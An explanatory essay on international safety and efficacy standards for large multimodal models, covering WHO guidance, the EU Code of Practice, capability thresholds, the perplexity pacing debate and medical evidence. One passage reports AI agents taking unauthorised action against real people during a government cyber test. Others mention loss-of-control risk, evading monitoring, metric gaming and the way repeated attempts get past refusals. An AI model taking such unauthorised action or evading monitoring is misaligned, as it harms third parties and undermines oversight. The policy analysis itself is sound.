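# International safety and efficacy standards for large multimodal models, and how companies' conformity could be checked

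## What are large multimodal models, and what is an international standard?

Large multimodal models (LMMs) are general-purpose AI systems that take in and produce more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. The best-known chatbots run on them. The same model can draft a letter, describe a photograph, write software or comment on an X-ray, and companies sell access to it across borders. Early in 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, published guidance on these models, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. In the last chapter, WHO called for governments to write international rules, which it argued could ensure that all companies meet minimum standards of safety and efficacy. WHO was writing about medicine, but in any field the minimum has to be set and each company's model checked against it.

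### One model, several companies

WHO defines an LMM as a model that accepts one or more types of data and whose outputs are "not limited to the type of data fed into the algorithm". The definition is also used outside medicine by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, whose *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats it word for word. WHO also uses the name "general-purpose foundation model", mostly when discussing law, and its guidance covers text-only language models. In 2024 it cautioned that nobody had yet shown these models could handle a wide range of tasks, but this is now outdated.

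A developer trains such a model on a very large body of examples. A text model learns to predict the next word. A medical LMM may also learn from scans, genomic data and readings from wearable sensors. Human raters then rank the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards answers that people rate highly, which are not always true. The developer does not give the model a list of permitted tasks at any stage.

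The uses of LMMs are harder to predict than those of older medical AI. When WHO wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of them for one or two narrow tasks. A regulator knows what to test in a program that spots bleeding on brain scans, but users of an LMM keep finding tasks that its maker never planned for.

The company that trains a model is often not the one that sells the finished product. WHO describes a chain with three roles. The developer builds the model and is usually a large technology company, though it can be a university or a national health system. The provider adapts the model for a particular use by training it further on specialised data (fine-tuning), building it into larger software, or adding plug-ins that filter and arrange its answers. The deployer puts the product to use, and may be a ministry of health,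 a hospital or a single doctor. One firm can hold all three roles.

In an invented case, company A trains a model, and company B fine-tunes it on clinical notes and sells a tool that drafts discharge letters, the summaries that patients take home from hospital. A hospital in Lisbon uses the tool in Portuguese, although B has warned that it tested the tool only in English. One letter then gives ten times the right dose of a blood thinner. A may have trained on poor data, B perhaps should have added a check on doses, and the hospital ignored B's warning. Each can fix only its own part. The hospital cannot retrain A's model, and A may not know that the hospital uses it.

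WHO expects companies to dispute who is responsible for harm. Developers may demand that the firms further down the chain carry the liability, while those firms may blame the choice of training data. Developers and providers may both claim that a regulator's approval ended their responsibility. WHO would assign each duty to whoever is best placed to carry it out. A deployer who received a clear warning and still used the model in an unsuitable setting should be responsible for the harm. Developers and providers keep some duties after the sale, such as supplying up-to-date technical documentation. An injured patient should be able to claim compensation even when it is hard to divide the blame. A standard therefore needs to specify which company must meet each requirement.

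### Standards, laws, treaties and pledges

A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements or methods. It is international when an international standards organisation adopts it. Two such organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish many of their AI standards jointly. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, for example when a hospital writes one into a purchase agreement.

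A law binds everyone in its jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. A treaty binds the states that join it, and normally applies to companies only once those states pass their own laws. A voluntary pledge is a company's promise about its own conduct. Companies can make pledges quickly, but they choose the terms and can abandon the pledges later. WHO accepts that pledges could reduce several risks in the short term, but says they cannot replace government oversight.

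WHO's guidance is advice to member states, not any of these four things. The review *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* illustrates how such advice differs from law. WHO names transparency, human autonomy and equity as core values. The European Union's AI Act turns similar values into duties for high-risk systems, whose makers must build in logging and meaningful human oversight and manage risks over the system's whole life. An inspector can check whether a system keeps logs much more easily than whether it is transparent enough.

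Advisory documents also vary in how useful they are to an inspector. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* compares several of them and rates WHO's measurement indicators as "limited". It finds none in the OECD's AI Principles. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST rates higher because it defines tiers of maturity, although a tier describes the organisation and not the quality of its model.

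That last distinction also applies to standards themselves, which come in four kinds. A company that advertises its "compliance" may mean compliance with any of them.

| Kind of standard | What it fixes | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | How an organisation runs itself: policies, roles, reviews, correction of faults | ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that develop, provide or use AI |
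| Process | The steps of a particular piece of work | ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of an AI system |
| Product performance | A level that the product must reach | An invented rule: a discharge-letter tool must give the prescribed dose correctly in at least 99.9% of letters |
| Test method | How to measure something, without saying which result is good enough | ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well machine-learning classifiers perform |

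Company A could hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a model that gets doses wrong, because the auditor checked how A assigns responsibility and reviews its risks and did not grade the model's answers. A test method does assess the answers, but two laboratories can follow it correctly and agree on the score without having a basis for judging whether that score is acceptable. Only a performance standard defines what is acceptable. It is the hardest kind of standard to write for a general-purpose model, because the drafters must first choose a task and then a tolerable rate of error. WHO suggests that governments issue target product profiles, which describe what a product for a given need should achieve.

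### Three different demands

WHO asks for safety, efficacy and respect for human rights, and a model can meet one of these requirements while failing another. A model is safe if its risk of harm stays acceptably low, both in ordinary use and in misuse that the maker could have foreseen. It is efficacious if it delivers the benefit its seller claims, for stated users and a stated task. Human-rights compliance means respecting what people are owed, such as privacy and equal treatment, and a good average result does not excuse a violation. WHO therefore wants governments to mandate human-rights standards "irrespective of risk or benefit".

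A large multimodal model can draft reports on chest X-rays. *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of such systems, lists several ways a fluent report can be wrong: it may contain findings that the image does not support, leave out an urgent abnormality, misstate how uncertain its findings are, or let the patient's history override what the image shows. Suppose the maker, worried about missed emergencies, sets the model to flag every doubtful shadow and tells radiologists to read every image themselves as well. Very few emergencies are then missed, but the radiologists have to read the drafts on top of all their old work, so they finish later than before. The model is safe, but if the seller promised that it would save radiologists time, it has no efficacy.

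Suppose a better version saves an hour a shift and misses no more than the radiologists did alone, so it passes on both counts. It could still have learned from scans and notes that hospitals linked without the consent the law required, and its accuracy figures would not reveal that. The same radiology review warns that each source of data may carry its own conditions on consent and reuse, and that dates, rare conditions and free text can together identify a patient even after names are removed. The version could also work well on average but badly for one group of patients. To address bias, the review recommends reporting results by subgroup and testing at sites unlike the one where the developers built the model. Those steps would reveal unequal accuracy but not missing consent, so an assessor of rights needs documents about the data as well as test scores.

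The three demands overlap. Poor accuracy for one group violates equal treatment and also endangers the people in that group. But evidence about one demand rarely shows whether a model meets the other two.

### From requirement to accreditation

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, such as testing, inspection, audit or certification. The basic process has four steps, which Company B's discharge-letter tool can illustrate.

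The first part of a standard is the requirement, which here is that at least 99.9% of letters give the correct dose. To be usable, the requirement must also specify which version of the tool, which language and what type of hospital it covers.

To test the claim, a tester draws letters at random from the hospitals in question and compares each with the prescription. If the tester finds no mistakes, about 3,000 letters are enough to support the claim at the usual 95% level of confidence, because a tool that was exactly 99.9% accurate would make no errors in 3,000 letters only about one time in twenty (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the tester finds even one mistake, more letters are needed. A test on English letters would provide little evidence of the tool's accuracy on Portuguese ones.

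Someone then has to judge the evidence. This assessor may be B itself (a first-party assessment), the hospital buying the tool (second-party), or a body independent of both (third-party). Certification is a written statement by an independent body that the tool meets the standard. WHO leans towards third-party assessment. It wants governments to require independent audits and impact assessments after the release of any LMM that deployers use on a large scale, with published results broken down by, for example, age, race or disability.

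The last link is the accreditation body, which assesses the certifier. It checks whether the certifier's staff are competent, whether its methods are sound and whether it is impartial. Impartiality is a concern because B pays the certifier's fees. The accreditation body does not itself judge whether B's tool works.

Vague requirements deserve at least as much worry as captured auditors and worthless certificates, which people outside the field tend to worry about most. Even an honest, competent and fully accredited assessor can do very little with a requirement that reads "the model shall be accurate".

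### WHO's case for a common minimum

WHO argued for making such requirements international in a chapter of the guidance it released on 18 January 2024 (WHO, *Headlines*). It promised then to update the text as the technology developed. Its page *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* lists the guidance but shows no revised edition, so the 2024 chapter remains WHO's statement of the case. WHO published another AI report in September 2026, but it covers the ethics review of health research (WHO, 2026).

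WHO makes the argument in one paragraph of chapter 8, starting with companies that want to be first to market. Suppose B and a competitor both plan discharge-letter tools, and a proper trial takes six months. Neither falls behind if both run the trial, but if only B does, the competitor signs up the hospitals in the meantime. B can't be sure the competitor will run a trial, so B skips its own, and the competitor does the same for the same reason. Both end up selling untested tools, though both might have preferred to start later. WHO fears this "race to the bottom", in which companies ignore standards of safety and efficacy.

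One government could stop that race at home by requiring the trial. But WHO points out that governments are also racing each other for technological supremacy, and a country that hopes to lead in AI may fear that strict rules will send investment elsewhere. A minimum that applies everywhere is therefore appealing, because no company gains by testing less than the minimum if none may sell without meeting it. According to WHO, common rules would also keep governments from writing regulations that favour or handicap particular companies or countries. A rule that only domestic laboratories may test imported models would be one example.

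This argument depends on buyers being unable to tell a tested product from an untested one. If they can, B's trial helps sell its product, and the race slows without any international rule. WHO gives some reason to think they can't, since developers had not disclosed their training data and many users accept authoritative-sounding answers uncritically. But it also writes that the lack of globally enforceable standards may discourage people from adopting these products, and buyers who hold back because they lack assurance would reward a company for testing. The chapter contains no documented case of an AI company that dropped a test because a rival had done so.

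More recent figures do show that use is more widespread than rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible*, reported that nearly two-thirds of the countries in WHO's European Region deploy AI diagnostics, while one in 12 has a strategy to govern AI. Competition could explain this gap, but so could a lack of staff or money in health ministries to write a strategy. WHO mentions inadequate resources as a reason protections fail.

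WHO's wording also varies in strength. It says that international governance "can ensure" the minimum, which leaves room for other routes, such as national law in a market too large for foreign companies to ignore. Elsewhere in the chapter, it predicts that substandard models will multiply unless governments jointly set "appropriate, enforceable standards". A standard in the strict sense has no force of its own, so WHO is asking for an agreed document, a law in each country that makes it binding, and an authority able to check compliance. It adds that high-income countries should not be the only ones to shape these. If governments supplied only the document, B and its competitor would face the same choice as before.

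## What could a safety standard require of a model and its maker?

A regulator needs an agreed, written document before it can enforce requirements. The European Union already has a detailed document of this kind for the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a *Code of Practice*, which companies may follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, which are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

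### Which models and which risks

The chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of harm to health, safety or rights on a scale that could affect the whole EU. The experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of a covered model, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company can count operations in advance, so it knows early whether the chapter will apply. But better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models, as the research group Epoch AI explains.

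The chapter does not cover Company B's discharge-letter tool, because the chapter applies to models and B sells a finished system. A tenfold overdose could also kill a patient without endangering the whole EU, which is the scale of risk the chapter addresses. Much of the everyday safety that WHO had in mind therefore needs other rules, such as those for medical devices.

An appendix to the chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the Commission gave lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons as an example of systemic risk when it announced the Code.

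### One risk, from identification to release

Suppose company A has trained a model and wants to sell it in the EU. Under the first commitment, A needs a Safety and Security Framework, a document that explains how A manages its models' systemic risks. A has to put the framework into practice, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models.

A then identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each. For biological weapons, one scenario might involve a person with basic scientific training who asks the model for help at every stage of an attack.

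To analyze the risk that a model could help someone carry out an attack, its maker gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as how far textbooks and search engines would already take an attacker. It also tests the model, works out which steps of the attack the model would make easier, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. After release, it keeps collecting evidence, since users will try things that the testers did not.

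The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes one suitable test. Novices try to complete a simulation of an attack's core steps, with and without access to the model, and the testers measure how much access raises the success rate. If 4 of 40 novices succeed without A's model and 12 of 40 succeed with it, the model seems to add 20 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points, so A can't tell whether its model helps a little or a lot.

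A still has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code requires signatories to write their own acceptance criteria and apply them. Some developers had already set such criteria in published policies. According to the Forum, those policies name capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a biological weapon. If A has adopted that criterion, it must judge whether a rise from 10% to 30% in a simulation shows that its model has this ability.

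If A concludes that it does, A needs safeguards. A could remove dangerous biology from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, scan conversations for signs of misuse, or offer the full version only to vetted laboratories. Some of these measures last better than others. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models (models whose parameters anyone can download) was effective and selective, but might not survive fine-tuning. A safeguard that works while A keeps the model on its own servers may therefore fail once A publishes the model's parameters.

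A then reassesses the risk with the safeguards in place and decides whether to proceed. The commitment covers development and use as well as sale, so an unacceptable level of risk could also stop A from training the model further or using it internally.

A signatory to the Code cannot repeat the same procedure for years. Signatories accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This keeps the Code from requiring the methods of 2025 indefinitely, but it makes an assessor's job harder, because the assessor has to know the state of the art on the day of the assessment.

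### Security and records

A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without A's filters or monitoring. Signatories therefore commit to protecting the model and the machines that hold it until they publish the parameters or securely delete them. The Code exempts a model if the public can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. AISI found in 2026 that, on cyber tasks, two leading open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap held for other capabilities, A's duty to guard a model would lapse within a year of its release.

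Before release, A sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model, its risks and its safeguards, and it must keep the report current. Smaller companies may give less detail. A also has to assign responsibility for each risk inside the company, fund the people responsible, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Company B benefits from a different chapter of the Code, on transparency. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories complete a standard form that covers a model's licensing, technical specifications, uses and datasets. They must also give relevant information to firms that build on the model.

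Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports where necessary. A full account of how a model was tested on biological weapons could help an attacker. Canada's AI safety institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data on such weapons, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

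### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published their management-system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. To earn a certificate, a company of any size must define which of its activities the management system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign roles. It must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, then select controls and justify omitting any that the annex lists. It must audit itself, have its management review the results, and correct faults. An outside auditor checks whether the company does all this.

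The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A's rule might, for example, allow release as long as fewer than half the novices complete the simulated attack. A could then run the test, record a success rate of 30%, obtain the required signatures and release the model. The auditor would find a documented rule, a completed test and a decision that follows the rule, so A would keep its certificate even though the model had tripled the novices' success rate.

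Company A could also earn the certificate in March and release a much more capable model in June. The audit samples how the company works over a period and does not require the auditor to have seen the new model.

The certificate still has some value, because an outsider could never reconstruct why A released the model if nobody at A was responsible for the biological test or if A kept no record of it. The EU Code has similar rules on responsibility and documentation. It also names specific risks and requires evidence about each model and a report to a public authority before sale. But it sets no numerical threshold, so a signatory with lenient criteria could follow many of the same steps as a strict one and reach the opposite decision, though the AI Office would see the reasoning.

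### Why a performance standard is hard to write

A standard for electric kettles can set a maximum handle temperature, which any laboratory can check by heating a kettle. Even the simplest measurement of a language model takes more care, because most chatbots choose each word partly at random and may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A requirement of "99% refusals" therefore means little unless it also specifies how many attempts an attacker gets.

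Fine-tuning on new data can also change how a model responds, so B's version may fail a test that A's version passed. Search tools, longer instructions or more computing time can change the result too. AISI found that raising the usual limits on AI agents' computing during a test changes both their measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve, so two honest laboratories using different limits could put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

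A performance standard would have to rely on basic testing methods that laboratories are still agreeing on. In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum called the science of measuring AI safety relatively immature. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. According to AISI's summary, it covers how to define a test's aim, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep logs.

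Someone also has to decide what counts as correct behaviour. Developers have begun to publish "model specs", which describe how they intend their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing these and lists eight open problems. Without a common specification, an assessor can check a model only against its maker's intentions.

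Legislators face a related dilemma about when to act. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies power to check it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design by arguing that premature rules could entrench ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed. The report says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed companies' frameworks should be. The argument for flexibility is reasonable for risks that people have only just begun to measure, but much weaker for B's discharge letters, because hospitals already know what a correct dose is.

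### Where to draw the line

A threshold can be based on the resources used to build a model, what the model can do, or the harm that might result. The examples below are invented, except for the figure from the AI Act.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | Better methods reach the same capability with fewer operations |
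| Prediction of text | A loss below 0.75 on an agreed test set | It misses what a model learns in later training |
| Capability | Novices succeed three times as often in a simulated attack | Tests are costly, and weak testing can miss an ability |
| Risk | More than a one-in-a-million chance per year of 1,000 deaths | Nobody has the data to estimate the probability well |

A risk threshold comes closest to what the public cares about, since it accounts for safeguards and for how many people would attempt an attack. But any estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened would be largely expert guesses. Most companies instead use capability thresholds. When a model crosses one, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back.

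*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Every policy in the original 2024 review used capability thresholds for things a model might be able to do, such as assist biological weapons development or cyberattacks, copy itself without human help, or automate AI research. These shared topics are a useful start for an international standard, but two companies can set their thresholds for biological weapons at very different levels.

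The comparison group matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the rule forbids any model that raises novices' success by more than 10 percentage points, and each developer compares its new model with the best one already on sale. Six successive models could each add five points, raising success from 10% to 40% without breaking the rule. A fixed comparison group, such as novices who have only a search engine, prevents this. But a company may then have to restrict a model that is hardly more dangerous than its rival's, which companies will resist unless the rival must do the same.

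The drafters also need to leave a margin between the trigger and the dangerous level. If A tests once every three months during training, the margin has to allow for three months of progress and for abilities that the testers failed to draw out. But the knowledge that could help an attacker overlaps with what vaccine researchers need, so a wide margin would restrict useful work long before the model posed a serious danger.

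### Perplexity as a common limit

Capability tests are slow, and developers run different ones. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a simpler yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The tester takes a passage of n words and records the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Then:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = eᴸ

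The average L is the "loss", or log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so L = ln(256)/4 ≈ 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

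In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. If so, a measure of prediction tracks the source of many abilities at once. He also published OpenAI's figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70.

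On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned the measure into a policy proposal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. To pass each limit, they would have to show that they had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argued, as WHO did for medical products, that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They did not say where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

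Pachocki had acknowledged several weaknesses himself, including the difficulty of comparing companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and each developer divides text differently. A second model might also give the sentence above a total probability of 1/256 but split it into eight tokens. Its perplexity would be 2, half the first model's, although the two predicted the sentence equally well. An international standard would have to specify both the test text and the unit to average over, such as characters.

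### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected to basing a limit on loss because it captures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as solving science problems or writing code.

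Loss and capability diverge in OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), on the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reported the figures that Kaplan used. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, found the same problem over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart.

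Kaplan's next objection was that companies could easily cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example, also used by others, of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single "zebra" in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An inspector would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme, and consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

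Kaplan also feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models depart from what people intend. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and he cited evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, noted another problem Anthropic had raised, which is that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

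In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He modelled the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their perplexity and release date. The scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed models. The data also come from a period without a limit, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably work harder on everything else, so the real slowdown might be smaller.

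These objections are reasons not to use perplexity as the only limit. Kaplan would track it together with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Perplexity could give an early warning, since a developer can measure it before the later stages of training begin. It doesn't measure whether A's model helps a novice build a weapon, so A would still need a separate test for each serious risk.

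### Requirements before release

If training can produce dangerous behaviour, assessing a model just before sale is too late. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. An assessor who looked only at products on the market would have had no reason to examine that test.

On 12 October 2026 the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which argued that rapid progress had outpaced several existing methods of managing risk and overseeing models, especially as risks now emerge during development. The institute thinks developers most urgently need technical methods and controls to address those weaknesses. AISI plans to work these out with developers and other governments' technical bodies rather than impose them, and hopes the results can later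 inform formal standards.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had gone further on one point, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The long-term aim is a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are under control, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to match the rigor of safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

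## What does efficacy mean for a model with no single intended use?

A safety case does not have to show that a model benefits anyone. To test for a benefit, an assessor has to know what the model is for. Medical regulators have long experience with such tests, which begin with the manufacturer's written claim.

### Judging a product by its claim

A company that wants to sell a drug for high blood pressure specifies the disease, the patients and the dose. It then usually runs trials in which patients are randomly assigned to the drug or to a placebo or older treatment. If the drug works well enough to justify its side effects, the regulator approves it for that use, but the approval is not evidence that the drug helps with other conditions, such as migraine.

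Regulators of medical devices, which include some software, also start from the manufacturer's declared purpose, or "intended use". For a program that spots bleeding on brain scans, a regulator can ask how many bleeds it found and how many false alarms it raised. There is often less evidence than for a drug. In the US, many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial.

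A general-purpose chatbot comes with no stated medical purpose, but someone with chest pain can still describe it to the chatbot and will usually get advice. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote in 2023 that models directed only at general purposes, whose developers make no medical claims, are "unlikely to qualify as medical devices". WHO quoted that statement in its guidance, along with the MHRA's view that a model probably does qualify if its developer adapts it for medicine or claims that people can use it for a medical purpose.

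The wording of a sales page can therefore matter more than how people use the product. If company B sells a symptom checker built on company A's model, B probably has to show a regulator that the checker works. A can offer the same model as a general assistant and give similar answers to the same patients without having to show that it works. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot made for health questions, and stated that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

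WHO would make it harder to rely on such statements. A developer that doesn't want its model used in medicine could refuse to license it to makers of health applications, block medical questions, or attach a clear warning and direct people to proper help. A developer that does none of this takes on duties of its own. For any model or application that counts as a medical device, WHO puts the burden of proof on the companies and wants evidence from randomised trials, since laboratory comparison with existing datasets is too weak.

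### Where the regulators stand

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from medical device rules. One condition is that the professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance and no longer intends to enforce device rules against some professional tools that give a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate.

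The EU's medical device law takes a product's intended purpose from the manufacturer's label, instructions and advertising. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment before sale. In 2024, WHO thought that chatbots that give medical advice would probably count as medical devices in both the EU and the US, and that those available at the time would probably fail the requirements.

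Britain's MHRA has run a "sandbox" called AI Airlock since 2024, where it works with companies on the problems that new AI devices pose for its rules. It also set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on regulating AI in health care. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which these and other regulators try to align their rules, published ten principles of good machine-learning practice in January 2025. The first is that developers should understand a device's intended use well. The principles are not binding and are of little help with a product whose maker declines to name a medical use.

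### From exam questions to patients' health

Once a company has named a use for its model, it can offer several kinds of evidence that the model works well for that use. The table lists them from cheapest to most expensive.

| Evidence | What the tester measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model's answers to written questions | Whether real users would supply the same facts |
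| Simulated use | The model's side of a conversation with a scripted or AI-played patient | What real people would do with the advice |
| Trial with real users | The decisions people make with the model's help | Whether those decisions improve anyone's health |
| Effect on patients | Recovery, hospital admissions, deaths | Whether the result holds in other clinics or for the next model |

Medical benchmarks mostly test the model on a case that an expert has already organized. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that the benchmark supplies a complete history, while a real patient may be frightened and only partly able to describe the problem. The scoring also often treats a missed emergency as no worse than a false alarm.

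Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) simulated that first contact in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. On 28 July 2026, they tested three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with four scripted patients. One patient opened with a misspelled message about vomiting and possible food poisoning. The patient mentioned diabetes, a skipped insulin injection and strange breathing only later, and together these suggest a life-threatening complication. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

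When the researchers added a short general instruction to ask the most urgent questions first, the figure fell to 0 of 12. But even with that instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start. With four cases, each run once per condition, the study is too small to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but it does show that a model's behaviour at first contact can depend heavily on a few lines of text that a provider adds.

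Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever sources they normally would. Participants read a medical scenario written by doctors, then named a condition that could explain it and decided what care to seek. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and was later published in *Nature Medicine*. All three models were released in April or May 2024.

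The models alone named a correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, as Hua and colleagues also report. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, and their users did so less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did at least as well as the users on both measures. Participants often left out relevant details and did not always pick up the model's correct suggestions.

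A buyer who saw only the 94.9% figure would have bought a product with no measurable benefit. But the participants were healthy people acting out a script, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. Newer models may also draw out more information, although the vomiting case suggests that the problem still existed in mid-2026.

### A consultation tool in Kenya

Clinicians can judge advice better than the public can. The largest studies of clinicians using a model come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

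Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians access to AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult, and treatment errors 13%. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without.

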